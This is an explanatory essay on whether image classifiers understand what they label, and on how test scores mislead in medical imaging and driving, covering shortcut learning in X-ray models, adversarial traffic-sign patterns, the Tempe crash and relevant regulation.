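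In a harder version, participants chose from all 48 labels. Zhou and Firestone report that 88% of participants agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. Dujmović and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that this figure is misleading, because two matches out of 48 were enough to count as agreeing. By the same method, 45% of blindfolded people would count as well. On average, participants matched the machine on about 10% of the images, compared with 2% expected by chance. Across both this version and a second one, in which people said what each picture showed, none of the 335 participants matched the machine on half or more of the images.

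How often people agree with the network also depends heavily on the alternative labels they are offered. The network labels one image, which has a bright orange curve, "volcano". With random alternatives, a person can pick "volcano" because nothing else on the list is orange. Dujmović and colleagues instead offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which fit the curve about as well, and did something similar for nine other images. With four labels to choose from, agreement was 49.8% when the alternatives were random and 28.5% when they were competitive, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The network also had all of these labels available, yet it was more than 99% confident in its choice. For static-like images that the team generated, agreement was at chance.

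So people can often see a resemblance that narrows down the options, but they usually can't see what makes the network certain. Zhou and Firestone suggest that the labels seem strange because a classifier can't distinguish between looking *like* something and appearing to *be* that thing. People can make this distinction, as when they see a cloud that looks like a dog, but a classifier has to choose the label that fits best. This is a reasonable excuse for mislabelling a fooling image, because none of the available labels is right. It doesn't justify labelling a slightly altered photograph of a cat "dog", since "cat" was also available. And a system that can't represent the difference between a cloud that looks like a dog and an actual dog lacks part of what people mean by understanding the category, even if its designers are to blame.

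### Performance and competence

The argument from fragility also assumes that a system that understood a category would show it in its answers. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, questions this by drawing on child psychology. Babies stare longer at an object that seems to float without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect unsupported objects to fall. They still drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, because poor control of their hands keeps their performance (what they do) below their competence (what they know).

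Sometimes a fairer test confirms the difference. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English words, so researchers tried to teach one chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. Nim learned some signs but never the grammar, which is better evidence of a real limit than a failure to speak would have been.

Firestone recommends the same care with machines. Researchers can give the machine human limits, as with the artificial eye in the 2018 experiment, or give people the machine's limits, as with the fixed list of labels. They can also adapt the task separately for people and machines. One study found that people's accuracy at recognising an object from a small patch of a picture collapses when the patch shrinks past a critical size, whereas networks' accuracy declines gradually. But the researchers had used people to choose the patches. When other researchers chose patches to suit the network, its accuracy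 collapsed in the same way.

Critics may also be comparing machines with people at their best, a bias Buckner calls "anthropofabulation" in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*. People make mistakes when shown a picture for 63 milliseconds, but we don't take this as evidence that they don't know what a dog is.

The distinction between performance and competence is useful only if something can count as evidence of hidden competence. Firestone cites the networks that Geirhos and colleagues trained on repainted pictures, which classified by shape once texture no longer indicated the label. But those networks were trained differently, so they show that a network of that design can learn to use shape, not that an ordinarily trained one already had that competence.

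A network can misclassify an image even when it represents the relevant features. Le and colleagues improved a Waterbirds network by retraining only its last layer, so the unchanged earlier layers must already have represented the birds. Similarly, when models gave the usual number of legs for five-legged animals, a simple classifier could still count the legs from the image encoder's output.

Firestone's distinction explains failures on unusual backgrounds better than failures caused by small adversarial perturbations. Adversarial training, the most successful defence against these perturbations, changes the weights throughout the network and teaches it to use different features. This looks more like acquiring a competence than removing an obstacle to one.

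Firestone also describes a failure that none of these allowances explains. Kim, Ricci and Serre trained nine convolutional networks to detect whether two simple shapes in a drawing were the same. The networks performed at chance or only slightly above it. People needed six examples to learn one such problem, while the best network was still not reliably above chance after a million. The drawings were clear, and people and networks had the same two answers to choose from. This was a limit of certain convolutional networks at the time, and Firestone mentions a later network that solved such problems inefficiently, by brute force. The failure also concerns a relation between shapes, so it doesn't settle whether a network that can't compare two outlines understands "duck".

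### Whether robust classifiers share human categories

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four ImageNet networks that had undergone adversarial training sort pictures much as people do. Networks that resist small changes should do so if sensitivity to those changes were the main difference between classifiers and people.

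The researchers took two networks at a time and searched for pictures on which they would disagree, such as one that the first network confidently calls a lion and the second a race car. They adjusted the inputs to an image generator rather than the pixels, so that the pictures would contain object-like forms and not static. For each pair of networks and each combination of labels, they made at least eight pictures and kept the three that produced the most disagreement, for a total of 1,008. Sixty people then chose between the two labels with no time limit, and ten people judged each picture.

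| What predicts a person's choice | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Each of the four networks, on pictures made to divide it from another | 48.6–51.3% |
| The same four networks, on pictures made to divide two of the others | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other robust networks, on all the pictures | 60.7–73.2% |
| The majority of the other nine people, on the pictures in the top row | 85.0–86.8% |

The scores in the top row are no better than chance, largely because of how the researchers chose the pictures. The networks did no better on the pictures on which all ten people agreed, scoring between 45.3% and 54.5%. Each picture was one on which two networks disagreed, so a person who sided with one automatically disagreed with the other. The four scores therefore have to average about 50%, however well the networks do on ordinary photographs. Two classifiers that matched people on 99 photographs out of 100 would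 also average about 50% if someone tested them only where they disagreed.

However, the selection didn't force every network to score about 50%. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one network's probabilities, that network scored 85.5% to 87.9% on the pictures made to separate it from the others. The scores with real people therefore show that none of the four networks was much closer to human judgement than the others, and that a search could find clear disagreements between each network and people.

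The 17 other networks give a fairer estimate of the gap because they had no part in making or choosing the pictures. On average, a network agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed 81.3% of the time. Some selection bias remains because the pictures had misled networks with similar training, so agreement on ordinary photographs would probably be higher. Pairs of the 17 networks agreed, on average, only 67.2% of the time, about as often as a network agreed with a person, so the networks evidently don't share a single non-human way of classifying these pictures. Among the 17, higher robust accuracy didn't go with closer agreement with people, although with so few networks, only a strong trend would be detectable.

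Other studies have found that adversarial training brings networks closer to human vision. According to Reznik and colleagues, Feather and colleagues (2023) and Gaziv and colleagues (2023) made pictures to control the internal responses or labels of robust networks, and found that the pictures had corresponding effects on people. In an earlier study of digits and CIFAR-10 classes, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) made pictures that robust and ordinary networks classified differently, and people's classifications tended to match those of the robust networks.

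These findings are compatible with the new ones. Adversarial training controls a network's answers only within a small distance of its training photographs, here 4 steps out of 255 per pixel value, and doesn't specify where the boundary between "lion" and "race car" should be beyond that. A robust network can share more of people's sensitivities than an ordinary one and still have many of its boundaries in different places from theirs. Reznik and colleagues tested only robust networks, so their results can't show how much adversarial training had helped. Testing ordinary networks on the same 1,008 pictures would give a first answer, because people's choices for all of them have already been recorded.

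## Trusting learned perception in medicine and driving

A hospital can use a classifier that doesn't understand pneumonia, as long as it makes few enough mistakes on that hospital's patients. The same goes for a car's pedestrian detector. Developers usually use a test-set score to estimate how many mistakes to expect. Some of the best-documented cases of misleading test scores come from chest X-rays.

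### Pneumonia and the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional networks on X-rays from two US hospital systems and tested them on X-rays from both systems and a third one. According to labels based on radiologists' reports, 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana University's network. Most of the Mount Sinai patients were too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Mount Sinai's labels also counted cases where a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

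The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random X-ray without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. These are the results for a network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays:

| Test X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
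| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did better on the combined set than on either part because the hospital predicts the label. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in the combined set came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other X-rays came from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the X-rays, therefore gives an AUC of about (0.92 + 0.80) / 2, or 0.86.

The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 looks like a network getting worse at a new hospital, but it did about as well in Indiana as it did within Mount Sinai, and better than within NIH. What it lost was mainly the advantage of knowing which hospital a patient was in. (The Indiana figure is imprecise, because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia.)

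A separate network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark left and right. But in a sample of NIH X-rays, most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital with 95% certainty, so cropping out the tokens wouldn't have hidden which hospital an X-ray came from.

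This shows that the information was available, but not that the pneumonia network used it. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues built training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and the same total number of pneumonia cases, and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, AUC was 0.739 on new X-rays from the same hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, AUC rose to 0.899 on X-rays from the same hospitals but fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana.

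### COVID-19 and the markers on the film

Early in the pandemic, several teams trained COVID-19 detectors on datasets in which an X-ray's source completely determined its label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt one such dataset for *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021). All 408 positive X-rays came from an online collection, largely of figures from scientific papers, and all of the more than 112,000 negative ones came from NIH. A detector could therefore use any consistent difference between the two collections to predict COVID-19.

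Networks trained on these images did very well on new images from the same sources, but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also did poorly on the first dataset, even though their positive and negative training examples came from the same region.

DeGrave and colleagues then edited individual images to find out what the networks were using. When they swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. In another negative image, moving the patient's shoulders to the top edge raised the odds about 700-fold. At most 4 in 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect.

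These are single examples, but they fit the heatmaps, which often highlighted the markers and the edges of the image. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease. They measured part of this directly, since half of the performance disappeared on the Spanish data. They inferred the rest from the presence of some shortcuts, such as the patient's position, in both datasets.

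### Newer systems

Medical imaging algorithms often do worse on outside data. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a proposal for checking lung-scan software after installation, cites a 2022 review in which 70 of 86 algorithms did worse on such data, about a quarter of the 86 substantially so. Performance can also drop within one institution. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) describes a COVID-19 classifier whose AUC was 0.76 on patients from the first year of the pandemic and 0.67 on a second group from the same institution, collected over a period that ran 11 months later.

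*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies up to 2025, describes a regional breast screening programme in the UK that tried commercial software at the vendor's preset threshold. The software flagged 48.3% of the women for further tests. Local calibration reduced this to 13.0%, but a software upgrade on the X-ray machines then roughly tripled the rate, so the programme needed a separate threshold for each version of the machines' software.

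This doesn't prove that the product uses a shortcut, because a classifier that relied only on real signs of cancer would also change its scores if an upgrade changed how those signs look. According to *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, radiologists working without AI also found cancers at different rates on different machines, and the researchers have no clear explanation.

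Direct evidence of shortcuts still comes from research models. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a program that adds signs of a chosen disease to chest X-rays. Researchers used it to find that several networks, including a large general-purpose one, used signs of other diseases as shortcuts for the disease they were meant to detect.

### Stickers on traffic signs

Much of the security research on driving concerns traffic signs. Researchers compute a pattern that misleads a sign-reading network, print it, and put it on or in place of a sign. They aim either to hide a real sign from the network or to make it detect a false one. People can see these patterns, so they aren't adversarial examples in the sense of a small perturbation.

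Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published hiding attacks on four car models from best-selling brands. Carmakers keep their networks secret, so the researchers computed the patterns on public networks and relied on them transferring to the cars. They tried 30 combinations of sign, attack, public network and car. Two worked reliably and the other 28 had no effect, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The average in the original papers was 51.6%.

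One likely reason is that these cars remember a sign from the moment they detect it until they pass it. To hide a sign, the pattern must therefore work every time the car could detect it. If it works 90% of the time and the car has ten independent chances, the sign stays hidden with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. A false sign only has to succeed once. Even if it works just 10% of the time, the probability of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. (Successive video frames look alike, so real chances aren't independent.)

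When Wang and colleagues took this memory into account, the success rates of some published hiding attacks fell from between 50% and 90% to at most 6.6%, even for attackers who knew the network's weights. So a car can resist an attack that fools its sign-reading network. But the same memory makes false signs more effective, and the road tests covered only hiding attacks.

### The crash in Tempe

In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and an operator sat behind the wheel. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records:

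- **5.6 seconds before impact:** Radar detected the woman, and the system classified her as a vehicle.
- **5.2 to 2.7 seconds:** Using lidar, the system switched several times between "vehicle" and "other".
- **2.6 seconds:** It changed the label to "bicycle".
- **1.5 seconds:** It went back to "other", and planned to steer around her.
- **1.2 seconds:** It chose "bicycle" again and predicted a collision. It then held off braking for one second, a delay that Uber had built in because of false alarms.
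- **0.2 seconds:** It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

The car hit her at 39 mph. The radar had first detected her when she was more than 100 metres away, and the car could have stopped from 44 mph on that road in about 22 metres.

The system never labelled her a pedestrian, because its design didn't allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the software also discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was moving into the car's path. The labels in the log came from radar and lidar, so this wasn't a failure of image classification. But an image classifier whose labels kept changing would cause the same problem in software designed this way.

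The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator, who was looking at a phone, and that Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks contributed. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as the system allows even when it can't avoid a collision.

### Changes in sensors and software

Carmakers have since made different choices about sensors. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, and its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), now relies on cameras alone. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, counts nine crashes in conditions such as glare or airborne dust, one of them fatal. The system is supposed to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver, but in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it gave no warning until just before impact. Tesla estimated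 that a later update might have affected three of the nine. These concerns are preliminary and led to a deeper investigation in March 2026. A crash rate can't be calculated from the nine crashes without a figure for distance driven.

Tesla has also replaced much of its hand-written driving code with a neural network that learned from video. Such a network doesn't have to pass a label like "bicycle" from one program to the next, so it may avoid the failure seen in Tempe, but it may leave investigators without a log of labels like the one above.

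Ford's hands-free system uses cameras and radar. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes a crash in Philadelphia in March 2024, when a Ford travelling at 72 mph at night hit a stationary car, killing two people. The camera system detected no threat. The combined radar and camera system detected the car 0.4 seconds before impact, but its confidence was too low to trigger the brakes. The NTSB blames the driver, who was impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone, and faults Ford for letting the system run 27 mph over the limit in a work zone.

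This model had done well in official tests of emergency braking. But the tests with a stationary car only went up to about 50 mph, and the two US programmes only tested automatic braking in that situation up to 25 mph. Ford told investigators that it didn't expect current systems of this kind to recognise a stationary vehicle as a hazard at night and at highway speed.

### From a test score to safety

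To get from "accurate on the test set" to "safe to rely on", one needs roughly these premises:

1. The classifier scored well on the test set, and the score counts the errors that matter.
2. The test set was large enough to show that such errors are rare, even in unusual cases.
3. The conditions of use are like those of the test, and will stay that way.
4. Nobody will choose inputs in order to cause errors.
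5. When errors do happen, something else will usually prevent serious harm.

A classifier can have high accuracy and still make the errors that matter. Only 1% of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so a program that always answered "no pneumonia" would be 99% accurate and miss every case. When Zech and colleagues set their network's threshold to catch at least 95% of the cases there, the network flagged about three-quarters of all the X-rays, and only 1.3% of those showed pneumonia. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm false alarms and missed cases do, which accuracy doesn't measure.

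The rule of three shows how much a test without any failures can prove. Suppose that each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of such a clean record solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p is about 3/n. So with 95% confidence, the failure rate is at most about 3/n. After 300 scans without an error, the rate could still be as high as 1%. With one error in n scans, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

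Before the crash, Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Even if none of those trips had involved a serious collision, the true rate could still have been 3 in 50,000, so three serious collisions in the next 50,000 trips wouldn't have been surprising. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would have to drive roughly 250 million miles without a death to show that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do.

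Even these figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. A thousand images of the same 50 patients are worth far less than a thousand patients. Developers also change their software, so old trips are partly evidence about old versions. And the bound applies to the mix of situations in the sample, not to each kind of situation. If someone crosses in front of the car away from a crosswalk on one trip in 10,000, then 50,000 trips include only about five such cases. Handling all five correctly would still be compatible with a failure rate of 45%. (With so few trials the 3/n shortcut is inaccurate, so this figure comes from the exact equation.)

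### Attackers, shifts and rare cases

Three different risks can therefore make a good score misleading:

- **Rare cases** occur under the same conditions as the test, but too seldom for the test to measure how well the classifier handles them.
- **A shift in conditions**, such as a new scanner, can raise the error rate for every patient at once.
- **An attacker** looks for inputs that fail, so it hardly matters how seldom they occur by chance.

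An error bound from the rule of three does not protect against an attacker. The sphere classifier of Gilmer, Metz and colleagues had adversarial examples even though its errors were far too rare for random testing to find.

Adversarial examples matter most directly where someone might attack the system, but researchers dispute how realistic such attacks are. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that anyone who studies a type of attack for security reasons should describe at least one plausible situation where someone would use it. Imperceptible changes often fail this test. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or take it down instead of adding a pattern that nobody can see.

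An attacker needs to hide a change to an image only if someone who could stop the attack will see the image. For example, an attacker might alter a scan so that an insurer's software approves a treatment but a doctor who opens the scan sees nothing odd. The doctor won't have the original for comparison, so the change has to look plausible but doesn't have to be tiny.

Carlini and colleagues argued in 2019 that small perturbations are worth studying even without a realistic attacker, because researchers can use them to test how a system behaves in the worst case and to help measure how far networks are from human abilities. An attacker who can make large changes to an image can also make small ones, so a network that fails against small changes can't be secure against an attacker who can make both.

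I think these are good reasons for the research, but robust accuracy doesn't measure safety. A network that withstood every change of 8 steps out of 255 could still fail in glare, on images from a new scanner, or when someone puts a sticker on a sign. Ford and colleagues found a link between adversarial examples and errors in random noise, which suggests that low robust accuracy may warn of trouble with noisy sensors. It is much less useful for predicting how a network will handle a pedestrian whom the designers didn't plan for.

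### Checks against a shift in conditions

External validation tests a classifier on data from places that supplied none of its training data. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) found that only 27 of the 78 studies it reviewed had done this. The median drop in accuracy was 6.4 percentage points.

Testing a network at other hospitals doesn't reveal shortcuts that work at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, which shows up on later X-rays. Zech and colleagues point out that a network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It might then do well at every hospital but miss untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis. The test images therefore have to come from other hospitals and from the same stage of care as the images the network will be used on.

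Covering part of an image can expose some of these shortcuts. If a network still detects a lung disease when the lungs are hidden, it must be using something else. *Mask of Truth* reports strong evidence of shortcuts from this test on chest X-rays. For glaucoma, an eye disease, the scores on masked images showed no sign of a problem, but the paper warns that a network can focus on the right region and still use the wrong feature there.

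Simulated changes can also be too mild. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) reports that standard stress tests predicted almost no loss of accuracy when mammography networks were used with a new scanner, but accuracy dropped substantially on real images from other scanners. Another method, which generates a version of each mammogram as if a different scanner had taken it, predicted the direction of the change in accuracy in 96% of cases but underestimated its size.

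A defined operating domain restricts a system to the conditions its developers have tested. This only works if the system enforces the limits, which Ford's didn't do for speed. The domain also has to account for everything that happens within those conditions. Uber limited its test cars to mapped routes, speeds of up to 45 mph and most kinds of weather, but people also cross mid-block on those routes.

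Conditions change after installation, so someone also has to monitor the results. The share of women whom screening software flags is easy to track because it doesn't depend on a diagnosis, so a jump like the one in the UK programme would soon be visible. Missed cancers take much longer to discover. Monitoring also depends on good records, and NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting of crashes.

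### Checks against rare cases and attackers

Reporting accuracy separately for each subgroup, as worst-group accuracy does, can reveal failures that don't show in the average. Only 11 of the 78 ultrasound studies checked results by the mother's characteristics, and five of those found gaps of more than five points between groups defined by body mass, ethnicity or stage of pregnancy. Such checks are less informative when groups are small, since by the rule of three, a perfect record on 30 patients is still consistent with an error rate of about 10%.

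A second sensor helps if it fails in different situations from the first. Suppose that a camera misses one hazard in 1,000 and a radar misses one in 100, independently. If either sensor can trigger the brakes, the car misses only one hazard in 100,000. If both must detect the hazard, the car misses about one in 90, which is worse than the camera alone. Designers sometimes require both anyway because radar can register a bridge as an obstacle, and braking hard for no reason is dangerous. The NTSB suggests that the system in Philadelphia may have required more than a radar signal to trigger emergency braking.

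Developers can defend against attackers by restricting who can alter images, comparing detected signs with a map, and hiring people to attack the system with methods designed for it. Adversarial training also helps, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary images, so it might do more harm than good in a hospital that keeps outsiders away from its scans.

Human review could in principle catch all three kinds of error, but people are poor at watching a system that rarely fails. The operator in Tempe was looking down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. Ford's system uses a camera to check that drivers are watching the road, but a brief glance ahead could reset its timer. A radiologist who reads a scan before seeing the software's answer provides a more independent check than one who only approves that answer. A vision-language model's written explanation can't replace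 human review, because such models can produce one without being given an image.

### Legal duties and standards

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, which the article mentions by name. The article doesn't set a minimum accuracy or a perturbation size that systems must withstand.

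These duties don't apply yet. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). The later date is for AI in products that EU safety laws already covered, a group that included medical devices in the original Act. Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars, which the Act leaves mostly to the EU's separate vehicle-approval rules.

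ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it make a documented case that their system is safe, covering its training data, testing and monitoring on the road. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* describes how most AI medical devices reach hospitals in the United States. The main route, known as 510(k), requires a maker to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. It doesn't require a prospective trial of whether patients do better. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 recommended that makers report accuracy by subgroup and plan how to monitor devices after sale, but FDA guidance isn't binding.

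The US rule on automatic emergency braking is more specific. From September 2029, most new cars and other light vehicles will have to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night with low-beam headlights. They must also avoid pedestrians at up to about 45 mph. Between 62 and 90 mph, the brakes only have to engage, and the rule doesn't specify how much they must slow the car. A car travelling at 72 mph, as in the Philadelphia crash, could therefore meet the standard and still hit the vehicle in front, although it would have to stop in time at the posted limit of 45 mph.
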